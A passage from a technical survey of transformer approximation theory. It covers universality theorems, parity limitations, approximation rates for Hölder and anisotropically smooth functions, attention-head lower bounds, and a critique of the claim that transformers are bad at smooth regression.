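$$L_{a,c}(\mu)=\frac{\int e^{c\,a^{\top}y}\,a^{\top}y\,d\mu(y)}{\int e^{c\,a^{\top}y}\,d\mu(y)}.$$

At $c=0$, $L_{a,c}$ is the mean of the tokens in the direction $a$, and its slope in $c$ is their variance. For example, the sequences $(1,2,5,6)$ and $(1,3,4,6)$ both have mean 3.5, but their variances are 4.25 and 3.25. Higher derivatives give the averages of all higher powers, which determine a distribution on a bounded set. Two distributions with the same $L_{a,c}$ for every $a$ and $c$ are therefore equal.

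The Stone–Weierstrass theorem then implies that sums of products of such head outputs approximate every continuous $\Lambda$. A single head cannot compute the product of two head outputs, because that product is an average over pairs of tokens. In the earlier proof for mixtures of experts, by contrast, the product of two softmax averages was again a softmax average. The construction therefore builds each product over several layers. An attention layer computes the next factor, and a feed-forward network multiplies it into a running product. Each token stores its original value, the output of the current head, the running product and a sum of finished products, which together take $d+3d'$ coordinates.

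The proof gives no approximation rate because feed-forward networks multiply only approximately, and only on a bounded range. That range depends on the head weights, and the Stone–Weierstrass theorem does not bound their size.

In the ICLR version of their paper, Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré (2025) also use the theorem to derive universality for permutation-invariant functions of a fixed number of tokens. The same reasoning covers equivariant functions, since at a fixed length their output at a token depends continuously on the token and the distribution. The reasoning also applies to sequences with repeated tokens, which the average-error constructions leave out.

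Kratsios and Furuya (2025) proved in *Is In-Context Universality Enough?* that feed-forward networks with trainable activation functions also have this kind of universality. They concluded that this universality does not explain the advantage of transformers over older networks.

A transformer of this kind cannot turn every distribution into every other, because equal tokens stay equal. For example, it cannot turn a context of zeros into one that is half zeros and half ones. *Universal Approximation of Measure-to-Measure Operators by Pushforwards* (2026) proves that transformers approximate all continuous maps between distributions on compact sets of inputs that satisfy an additional condition on their level sets.

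### Adding order and a causal mask

The 2024 paper also states a theorem for causal masks, in which every token has a time between 0 and 1. The attention layers use time only in the mask, so identical tokens stay identical, as they do with relative encodings. In the 2026 theorem, Furuya and colleagues instead append the normalised position $i/n$ to token $i$ as an extra coordinate.

With this choice, a longer sequence is a finer sampling of the same interval from 0 to 1, like a temperature record of one day with a reading every minute instead of every hour. The theorem assumes that the tokens $z_1,\dots,z_n$ lie in the unit ball and satisfy

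$$\|z_j-z_i\|\le\omega\Big(\frac{|j-i|}{n}\Big)\qquad\text{for all } i \text{ and } j,$$

with the same function $\omega$ at every length. This function, the common modulus, must be continuous, nondecreasing and concave, with $\omega(0)=0$. For $\omega(r)=r$, neighbouring tokens differ by at most 0.1 when $n=10$ and by at most 0.001 when $n=1{,}000$.

Without such a condition, sequences with nearly the same distribution could require opposite outputs. The sequences $0,1,0,1,\dots$ and $1,0,1,0,\dots$ differ at every position, but for even $n$, moving each token by one position turns one sequence into the other, so their distributions of tokens and positions are only $1/n$ apart. A common modulus rules out such rapid alternation in long sequences.

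The targets form a family $F_1,F_2,\dots$ with one function for each sequence length. Each $F_n$ is continuous and causal, so its output at position $i$ depends only on the first $i$ tokens. The family is continuously extendable if the $F_n$ approach a continuous map $F_\infty$ from paths to paths. Joining consecutive tokens with straight lines turns a sequence into a path, and the outputs of $F_n$ are joined in the same way. The difference between this output path and the result of applying $F_\infty$ to the input path is then measured, and its largest value over all allowed inputs must go to zero as $n$ grows. At any finite number of lengths, the targets may be arbitrary continuous causal functions.

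For every continuously extendable family and every $\varepsilon>0$, Theorem 2.4 gives one transformer $T$ with

$$\sup_{n\ge1}\ \sup_{z}\ \max_{i\le n}\ \|T(z)_i-F_n(z)_i\|<\varepsilon.$$

The transformer has a single masked attention layer with $H$ heads of size 1. Each token has $d+H+2$ coordinates: its $d$ original ones, the position $i/n$, a constant 1, and one empty coordinate per head. Each head writes one number into its empty coordinate. A ReLU network with one hidden layer then computes the output from all the coordinates. The numbers of heads and hidden units depend on the target and on $\varepsilon$, but not on $n$.

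### How the heads identify the history

At position $i$, the masked layer averages over the pairs $(z_j,\,j/n)$ with $j\le i$. The distribution of these pairs determines the entire history. Its smallest position is $1/n$, which gives the length $n$, the number of distinct positions is $i$, and each position is paired with its token. The distribution can therefore serve as a context id, but it requires no rounding and still works when tokens repeat.

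The heads compute the averages $L_{a,c}$ of this distribution, with the constant coordinate as the query. By the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a polynomial in finitely many of these averages approximates the target. Because of the common modulus, the histories of all lengths and their continuous limits form a compact set. The same finite set of heads therefore works for every length. The final ReLU network approximates the polynomial.

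The network can compute $1/n$ from the positions $i/n$, so it needs no separate input for the length. An attention head with equal scores returns the average position so far, $(i+1)/(2n)$. Doubling this and subtracting $i/n$ leaves $1/n$. At the third of ten tokens, for example, the average position is 0.2, and $2\times0.2-0.3=0.1$.

This construction keeps attention spread out, unlike those that imitate hardmax. All scores lie between $-\sqrt2$ and $\sqrt2$, so no token receives more than $e^{2\sqrt2}/i$ of the attention at position $i$, or 1.7 percent at position 1,000. A deeper version multiplies the averages one at a time, as in the 2024 proof, and needs only $d+1+3d'$ coordinates and at most $d'$ heads per layer.

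Conversely, if transformers with position $i/n$ and weights independent of $n$ can approximate a family on these inputs uniformly over all lengths, that family must be continuously extendable. For fixed weights, the sums in masked attention converge to integrals as the sampling becomes finer, so every such transformer has a continuous limit. Uniform approximation preserves this property. The converse holds for any finite depth, so extra layers do not enlarge the class, although they may make the network smaller.

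### Returning the first token

The target that returns the first token at every position, $F_n(z)_i=z_1$, is causal and continuous. Its extension is $F_\infty(x)(t)=x(0)$, the starting value of the path. Joining the outputs by straight lines gives this constant path, so the difference in the theorem's condition is zero at every length.

A single head shows how one network can do this at all lengths. If token $j$ has score $-\lambda j/n$ and value $z_j$, the head averages the tokens near the beginning, and their mean distance from the first position is at most $1/\lambda$ for every $n$. With $\omega(r)=r$ and $\lambda=100$, the error is therefore at most 0.01.

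The same head fails on arbitrary strings of zeros and ones. At the end of a string of 10,000 bits, it gives the first bit only 1 percent of its attention, so changing that bit barely changes the output. The modulus excludes this case because it forces the tokens next to the first token to change when the first token does.

### Parity

The parity function, which returns 1 if the number of ones so far is odd and 0 if it is even, fails the conditions of both theorems. The sequences $(1,0)$ and $(1,1,0,0)$ have the same distribution but opposite parities, so parity cannot be written as a function $\Lambda(\mu,x)$. In the causal theorem, the sequence of all ones satisfies every modulus, but its parities are $1,0,1,0,\dots$. Joining them by straight lines gives a zigzag that gets faster as the sequence gets longer and approaches no continuous path.

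A fixed transformer with position $i/n$ therefore cannot approximate parity at all lengths. On the all-ones sequence, its output at the last token approaches a limit as $n$ grows, while the correct answer alternates between 0 and 1. So the worst-case error over all lengths is at least ½, and a network that always outputs ½ attains it. Furuya and colleagues make the same argument for the target $(-1)^n$, for which the smallest possible worst-case error is 1.

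A related limit holds for bit strings, without any smoothness. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) proves that changing any one symbol except the last changes a softmax transformer's final output by at most $C/n$, where $C$ depends on the weights. Flipping one bit always changes a string's parity, so for long strings the network must give nearly equal outputs to two strings whose parities are 0 and 1.

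Some transformers decide parity correctly at every length, provided that the answer is whichever of two outputs is larger, however small the difference. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) constructs one whose confidence falls towards that of a random guess as the string grows. Layer normalisation can restore the confidence because it can magnify small differences. The same paper also addresses a different problem, which is that trained transformers can fail on strings longer than those in training when the answer depends on a single token, such as the first. It proposes multiplying the attention scores by $\log n$, where $n$ is the length of the string. A score advantage of 2 then becomes a factor of $n^2$ in the attention weights, so one token can keep almost all the attention in a string of any length.

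Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, proved that one layer is not enough even by this weaker standard. They count the bits whose flip changes the answer, averaged over all strings, which gives $n$ for parity. In a one-layer transformer, once the last bit is fixed, each head output at the last position is a ratio of two affine functions of the other bits. A fixed number of polynomial inequalities then determines the answer, so the average is at most $\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors. Four softmax layers are enough, with positional encodings that do not depend on $n$ but grow with the position. Because these encodings are unbounded, neither universality theorem covers this network.

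At any single length, parity is no obstacle, because a large enough network can store the answer for each of the $2^n$ strings.

### A narrower class of functions

The table compares the components with those of the first fixed-length theorem for ordered sequences.

| | Yun and colleagues, with $E$ | 2024 theorem | 2026 theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | grow with $n$ and accuracy | grow with accuracy | 1 |
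| Heads per layer | 2 | at most $d'$ | grow with accuracy |
| Coordinates per token | $d$ | at most $d+3d'$ | $d+H+2$ |
| Task of the feed-forward layers | rounding, storing outputs | multiplying head outputs | computing a polynomial |
| Position | $E$, added to the tokens | none | $i/n$, an extra coordinate |
| Error | average | worst-case, all lengths | worst-case, all lengths |

In the construction of Yun and colleagues, the number of layers grows with $n$, but each token keeps $d$ coordinates. Furuya and colleagues incorrectly wrote in 2024 that the construction needs a token dimension that grows with $n$.

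The new theorems use the same kinds of component as the old ones and bound the worst-case error, but they cover a narrower class of target functions. Yun and colleagues cover every continuous function at one sequence length. The 2024 theorem allows arbitrary tokens, but it covers only functions that don't depend on token order and excludes those that depend on a single token in a long context. The 2026 theorem covers functions that depend on order, but only for sequences that vary smoothly.

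This condition fits physical measurements better than text. Furuya and colleagues measured the slope, on logarithmic scales, of the largest difference between two tokens against the distance between them. A slope near zero means that neighbouring tokens can differ almost as much as distant ones. For weather data tokenized by a pretrained time-series model, the slope was 0.34 with overlapping time windows and 0.17 without overlap. For Wikipedia text with BigBird's input embeddings, it was 0.012.

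Text grows by adding words to the end of the sequence, not by finer sampling. Each new word increases $n$ and so changes the position $i/n$ of every earlier token. A model that writes one word at a time does not know the final length in advance.

The guaranteed accuracy improves very slowly with size, even for suitable data. If the target changes at most in proportion to the change in the history, the bound for a network with $p$ parameters is proportional to

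$$\Big(\frac{\log\log p}{\log p}\Big)^{1/(d+2)}.$$

For $d=1$, going from a billion parameters to a billion billion lowers this expression only from 0.53 to 0.45. Part of this slowness is inherent to the problem. For inputs with $\omega(r)=Lr^{\alpha}$, Furuya and colleagues prove that any scheme that stores an approximation to every such target in a limited number of bits also improves only logarithmically as that number grows.

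## What the constructions cost: depth, heads and parameters

The number of heads or layers in a theorem is a poor guide to the size of the network. A network may need millions of columns if it has only one head, or millions of layers if its layers are narrow.

The table lists the components that each of the main constructions needs to approximate an arbitrary continuous function, equivariant or not, on the same example grid. The input has three two-dimensional tokens, or six coordinates, so a grid width of 0.1 gives a million cells.

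| Construction | Active attention layers | Heads per layer | Columns per softmax | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues, with $E$ | 301 | 2 | 3 | 114 million |
| Kajitsuka and Sato, 2023, with positions | 1 | 1 | 3 | 12 million |
| One-head lookup | 1 | 1 | 4 million | 22 million |
| Two attention layers | 2 | 4 million, then 6 | up to 1 million | over 10 million |

The count for the one-head lookup leaves out 16 trillion fixed entries in its added layer, nearly all of them zero.

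All four networks store six output numbers for each of the million cells, so each has at least six million weights. One network stores these numbers in three million feed-forward layers, another in the hidden units of one wide layer, a third in the columns of a softmax, and the fourth in a linear map between two attention layers. Kajitsuka and Sato's 2024 memorisation result implies that about 1,700 very precise weights would be enough, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

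### What a rate theorem adds

No single formula for the size of a network with error $\varepsilon$ can cover all continuous functions, because they can change arbitrarily fast. A rate theorem therefore limits how fast the target may change. The usual condition is Hölder continuity,

$$|f(X)-f(Y)|\le K\|X-Y\|^{\alpha},\qquad 0<\alpha\le1,$$

for each output number. With $\alpha=1$, this is the Lipschitz condition. On a grid of width $\delta$, such a function varies within a cell by an amount of order $\delta^\alpha$. An error of $\varepsilon$ therefore requires a width of order $\varepsilon^{1/\alpha}$, and the grid has on the order of $\varepsilon^{-dn/\alpha}$ cells.

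Three recent papers achieve this rate with different architectures. *Approximation Bounds for Transformer Networks with Application to Regression* (Jiao, Lai and colleagues, 2025) uses wide feed-forward layers. *Learning Theory of Transformers* (May 2026) adds blank tokens to the input. *Approximation Error Upper and Lower Bounds for Hölder Class with Transformers* (He, Jiao and colleagues, May 2026) stacks narrow blocks.

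| Construction | Blocks | What grows like $\varepsilon^{-dn/\alpha}$ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues | 2 | hidden units | average |
| Jiao and colleagues | $2+2dn$ | hidden units | worst-case |
| *Learning Theory of Transformers* | 2 | tokens and heads | worst-case |
| He and colleagues | $\varepsilon^{-dn/\alpha}$ | blocks | average |

For average error, Jiao and colleagues need only one head of size 1 per layer. Their proof uses an idea from the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, as the prefix construction of Petrov and colleagues does, and its attention layers only average the tokens. For worst-case error, they need more heads because the network must also be accurate near the boundaries between cells. They evaluate the network on slightly shifted copies of the input and take medians, which removes the errors of any copy that falls near a boundary. With three shifts per coordinate,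 this requires $3^{dn}$ heads, or 729 in the example.

*Learning Theory of Transformers* uses two transformer blocks to compute the softmax average of the one-head lookup. The first token holds the whole input as one vector, and each of the other tokens starts with only a sinusoidal positional encoding. The first block gives each token the score and the stored value for one grid centre, and the single head of the second block averages the values. This construction doesn't need the one-head lookup's linear map over the whole sequence, but its first block needs a very large number of heads, two more than there are tokens.

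With the theorem's explicit constants, approximating a function of six numbers with $K=\alpha=1$ and a worst-case error of 0.1 takes up to $5.7\times10^{13}$ tokens and $5.7\times10^{15}$ weights, far more than the method needs. Dividing each coordinate into 13 intervals gives 4.8 million cells and puts every input within 0.095 of a cell's centre, so a sufficiently steep softmax over these centres has an error below 0.1. Two constructions with the same rate can therefore differ in size by a factor of ten million.

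### The curse of dimensionality

With six coordinates and $\alpha=1$, halving the error multiplies the bound by $2^6=64$. A BERT-Base input of 512 tokens with 768 numbers each has 393,216 coordinates, so the factor has 118,370 digits. This exponential growth with the number of coordinates is called the curse of dimensionality.

He et al. prove that networks of fixed width cannot avoid it for Hölder functions. A Hölder function can have a small bump in every grid cell, each pointing up or down independently of the others. If the bumps are slightly higher than $\varepsilon$, a network with a worst-case error of $\varepsilon$ must have the correct sign at the peak of each one. A family of networks that approximates all Hölder functions must therefore be able to produce every pattern of signs on about $\varepsilon^{-dn/\alpha}$ points. Their theorem uses average error, which allows a network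 to get a few signs wrong, so the argument must also cover patterns that are nearly right.

The largest number of points on which a family can produce every pattern is its VC dimension. For networks with $\omega$ weights that perform $t$ operations, including exponentials, it is at most

$$t^2\,\omega\,\big(\omega+19\log_2(9\omega)\big).$$

At fixed width, $t$ and $\omega$ are both proportional to the number of blocks $B$, so the VC dimension is at most of order $B^4$. This gives

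$$B\ \gtrsim\ \varepsilon^{-dn/(4\alpha)}.$$

For six coordinates and $\alpha=1$, halving the error multiplies the lower bound by 2.8 and the upper bound by 64. For the BERT-Base input, halving the error multiplies even the lower bound by a number with 29,593 digits.

Kajitsuka and Sato's memorisation result suggests that the upper bound can be improved. For $N$ of order $\varepsilon^{-dn/\alpha}$ grid sequences of a fixed length, the number of weights it uses, $\sqrt{nN}$, grows like $\varepsilon^{-dn/(2\alpha)}$ up to logarithmic factors. In the example, this is a factor of 8 each time $\varepsilon$ is halved. This is also the exponent that He and colleagues name as the goal for a better lower bound. Proving that bound would require showing that the VC dimension grows only like $B^2$, as it does for deep ReLU networks without attention.

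The curse of dimensionality is not specific to transformers. Jiao and colleagues note that their parameter count matches the best known upper bounds for fixed-depth feed-forward and recurrent networks. These rates therefore show no advantage from attention for general Hölder functions.

### Targets with few important coordinates

Approximation rates can be much better when the output depends strongly on only a few coordinates. *Approximation and Estimation Ability of Transformers for Sequence-to-Sequence Functions* (Takakura and Suzuki, 2023) proves this even for sequences that are infinitely long in both directions. The target functions are shift-equivariant, meaning that shifting the input shifts the output by the same number of positions.

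The output at one position is written as a sum of products of sines and cosines of the input coordinates, and the theorem requires the high-frequency terms to be small. Each coordinate has its own smoothness $a$. A large $a$ means that the output varies slowly with that coordinate, so the coordinate matters little. The theorem assumes that these values, sorted as $a_1\le a_2\le\dots$, satisfy $a_j\ge j^q$ for some $q>0$, and that smoothness grows at least logarithmically with the distance from the output position. Few coordinates are then important, and most of them are near the output position.

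For what they call anisotropic smoothness, a network with $N$ weights achieves an average error, weighted by the distribution of the data, of

$$N^{-a^\dagger},\qquad \frac1{a^\dagger}=\sum_j\frac1{a_j},$$

up to logarithmic factors. If $a_j=j^2$, the sum is 1.645, and halving the error multiplies the number of weights by about 3.1, although the input is infinite. By contrast, $dn$ coordinates that all have smoothness 1 would give a sum of $dn$, which is the rate for Lipschitz functions again. The rate is only useful if the sum is finite. For the stricter condition of mixed smoothness, $a^\dagger$ is simply $a_1$.

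The transformer has one attention layer followed by a deep feed-forward network, which contains almost all the weights. To reach an error of $2^{-T}$, the transformer can ignore coordinates with smoothness much greater than $T$, which leaves on the order of $T^{1/q}$ coordinates. It needs about that many heads, and each head copies the token at a fixed distance from the current position. The positional encoding makes this possible with only two extra coordinates, $\cos(i\phi)$ and $\sin(i\phi)$ at position $i$, because rotating the query by a fixed angle gives the token at the corresponding distance the highest score.

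A second theorem covers targets whose important tokens vary with the input. The first attention layer helps compute each token's importance. Later layers extract the most important tokens one at a time and mark those already used. The rate is the same, but the number of blocks grows like $T^{1/q}$, and the attention weights must depend on the tokens.

Takakura and Suzuki tested whether only a few features matter in practice by masking patches of two zebra photographs and running a pretrained image transformer on them. The model still classified both photographs correctly with about 90 percent of the patches hidden. This is weak evidence for the assumption, because a search algorithm chose which patches to hide in order to keep the probability of the correct answer high.

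*Approximation Rate of the Transformer Architecture for Sequence Modeling* (Jiang and Li, 2023) derives an approximation rate for a single-layer transformer with one head, using complexity measures designed for nonlinear relationships within sequences.

If the inputs lie on a smooth $m$-dimensional surface, the exponent in *Learning Theory of Transformers* falls from $dn/\alpha$ to $m/\alpha$. Shi and Labate (2026), in *Dimension-independent Approximations on Low-dimensional Manifolds using Transformers*, prove a bound whose constant factor doesn't depend on the number of coordinates either, though their attention uses ReLU instead of softmax. In their experiment, the error on a circle was nearly the same whether they placed the circle in 2 dimensions or 512.

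### Too few heads

One head is enough for universality, as Kajitsuka and Sato's theorem shows. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation*, ask what a small number of heads costs. Their targets first extract $D$ features from the sequence and then combine them:

$$H(X)=F_0(z_1,\dots,z_D),\qquad z_i=\min_{t\in S_i}f_i(x_t).$$

Each $S_i$ contains at least a quarter of the positions. For example, the sum of the smallest $x_t^2$ and the smallest $(1-x_t)^2$ has $D=2$, because the network has to find the token closest to 0 and the token closest to 1. With a large enough $D$, targets of this kind approximate every continuous function from sequences to vectors.

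The network has one attention layer between two token-wise networks, and its output comes from an extra token at the end. With $D$ heads of size 2, each head can find one minimum by giving high scores to low values of $f_i$, so that a steep softmax returns nearly the smallest value. The number of weights then grows like $\varepsilon^{-\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ depends on how hard $f_i$ and $F_0$ are to approximate with an ordinary network, not on the sequence length.

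With $s<D$ heads of size $m$, the number of weights must grow at least like

$$\varepsilon^{-k},\qquad k=\frac{n/4-s-D+1}{(m+1)s+1}-1.$$

In the example with two features, one head of size 2 gives the exponent $k=n/16-1.5$. For $n=128$ tokens, $k=6.5$, so halving the error multiplies the lower bound by about 90.

The proof is a counting argument. If there are fewer heads than features, the tokens that receive the most attention miss the region around at least one of the $D$ minima. The number of sequences that differ only within that region grows like $\varepsilon^{-(n/4-s-D+1)}$. The attention layer summarises the region by only $m+1$ numbers per head, consisting of a weighted average of length $m$ and a total weight. Two of the sequences must therefore produce attention outputs within about $\varepsilon^{k+1}$ of each other, although their targets differ by more than $3\varepsilon$.

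The final network must amplify this tiny difference into a large one. Yu and colleagues limit every weight to at most 1 in absolute value, so only a very wide network can be steep enough. They acknowledge that larger weights would remove the exponential growth, but consider weights that large unrealistic. The result therefore concerns precision as much as the number of parameters. Kajitsuka and Sato's one-layer contextual mapping also depends on extreme precision.

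Larger heads are another solution, because $k$ falls as $m$ grows. A single head of size $nd$ can store the entire sequence by placing each token in its own block of coordinates, and the feed-forward network can then approximate the target function.

Yu and colleagues trained one-layer networks to output the sum of four maxima, each taken over the tokens in a different direction, so $D=4$. In one version, they kept the total size of the heads at about 32. The table gives the best validation error over several runs, as a fraction of the target's variance.

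| Heads | Size of each head | Error, 8 tokens | Error, 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 0.0175 | 0.0303 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.0072 | 0.0102 |
| 3 | 11 | 0.00021 | 0.00048 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.0000013 | 0.0000006 |
| 5 | 7 | 0.0000022 | 0.0000003 |

The error falls more than a hundredfold from three heads to four, and with fewer than four it is larger for longer sequences. This is strong evidence that the number of heads affects what a network of a given size learns. But the theorem does not explain these numbers, since $k$ is negative for every network in the table with fewer than four heads. With two layers, two heads per layer were enough, which led Yu and colleagues to conjecture that the total number of heads across layers must be at least $D$.

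The results on real data are less clear. On MS MARCO, a collection of search queries and text passages, two-layer networks were trained to pick the correct passage from up to 64 candidates. With 64 candidates, training accuracy rose from 15 percent with one head to 99 percent with twelve. But each additional head also made the network wider, so the improvement may come from the network's size. Validation accuracy, measured on new queries, was highest with two heads, at 14 percent, and fell to 9 percent with twelve.

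### Are transformers bad at smooth functions?

Nath, Khadilkar and Bhattacharyya conclude that "Transformers are bad at approximating smooth functions" (*Transformers are Expressive, But Are They Expressive Enough for Regression?*, 2024). They start from the block count of Yun and colleagues, which grows as $n(1/\delta)^{dn}$, and show that a piecewise constant approximation needs a small $\delta$ where the target changes quickly. In their example, $d=1$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta$ is at most 0.2, which gives on the order of $n\cdot5^n$ layers, or about 98 million for ten tokens.

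However, this is the number of layers in one construction, and the two-block networks of Jiao and colleagues and of *Learning Theory of Transformers* show that such depth is unnecessary. A transformer also does not have to approximate a smooth function by constant pieces. For example, its skip connections compute the identity function exactly, with no active layers.

Nath and colleagues are right that the required transformer size can grow exponentially with sequence length, and the lower bound of He and colleagues now proves this for Hölder functions. This growth comes from the size of the function class. It does not make smooth functions harder to approximate than piecewise constant ones, since specifying arbitrary values on equally small cells takes just as much information. Additional smoothness makes approximation easier, as the rates of Takakura and Suzuki show.

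Their experiments compare two tasks. In the first, a transformer predicts the values of a smooth function, and in the second, it only has to assign each value to one of five classes. With 15 layers, the failure rate was about 0.8 in the first task and 0.3 in the second, but failure is defined differently in each. In the first task, a prediction fails unless it is closer to the correct answer than to every other answer in a test set of 20,000.

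This criterion is so strict that a failure rate of 0.8 is compatible with accurate regression. If the answers are single numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, that rate corresponds to a typical error of only 0.00004. If each answer consists of three such numbers, it corresponds to an error of about 0.013 in each. The criterion becomes easier to meet with more outputs because the answers lie further apart, which may be why the failure rate fell when Nath and colleagues increased the number of outputs.

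Statistical theory also contradicts the general conclusion. *Learning Theory of Transformers* shows that the two-block network with the smallest training error on $M$ noisy samples has an expected squared error of order

$$M^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+dn)}\log M.$$

No method can improve on this rate for all Hölder functions by more than a logarithmic factor. With six coordinates and $\alpha=1$, halving the squared error takes about 16 times as many samples at this rate, compared with about 8,000 times as many under the bound of He and colleagues for deep, narrow transformers. They attribute their slower rate mainly to their loose estimate of the VC dimension. The better rate assumes that training finds the weights with the smallest training error, which none of these papers proves.
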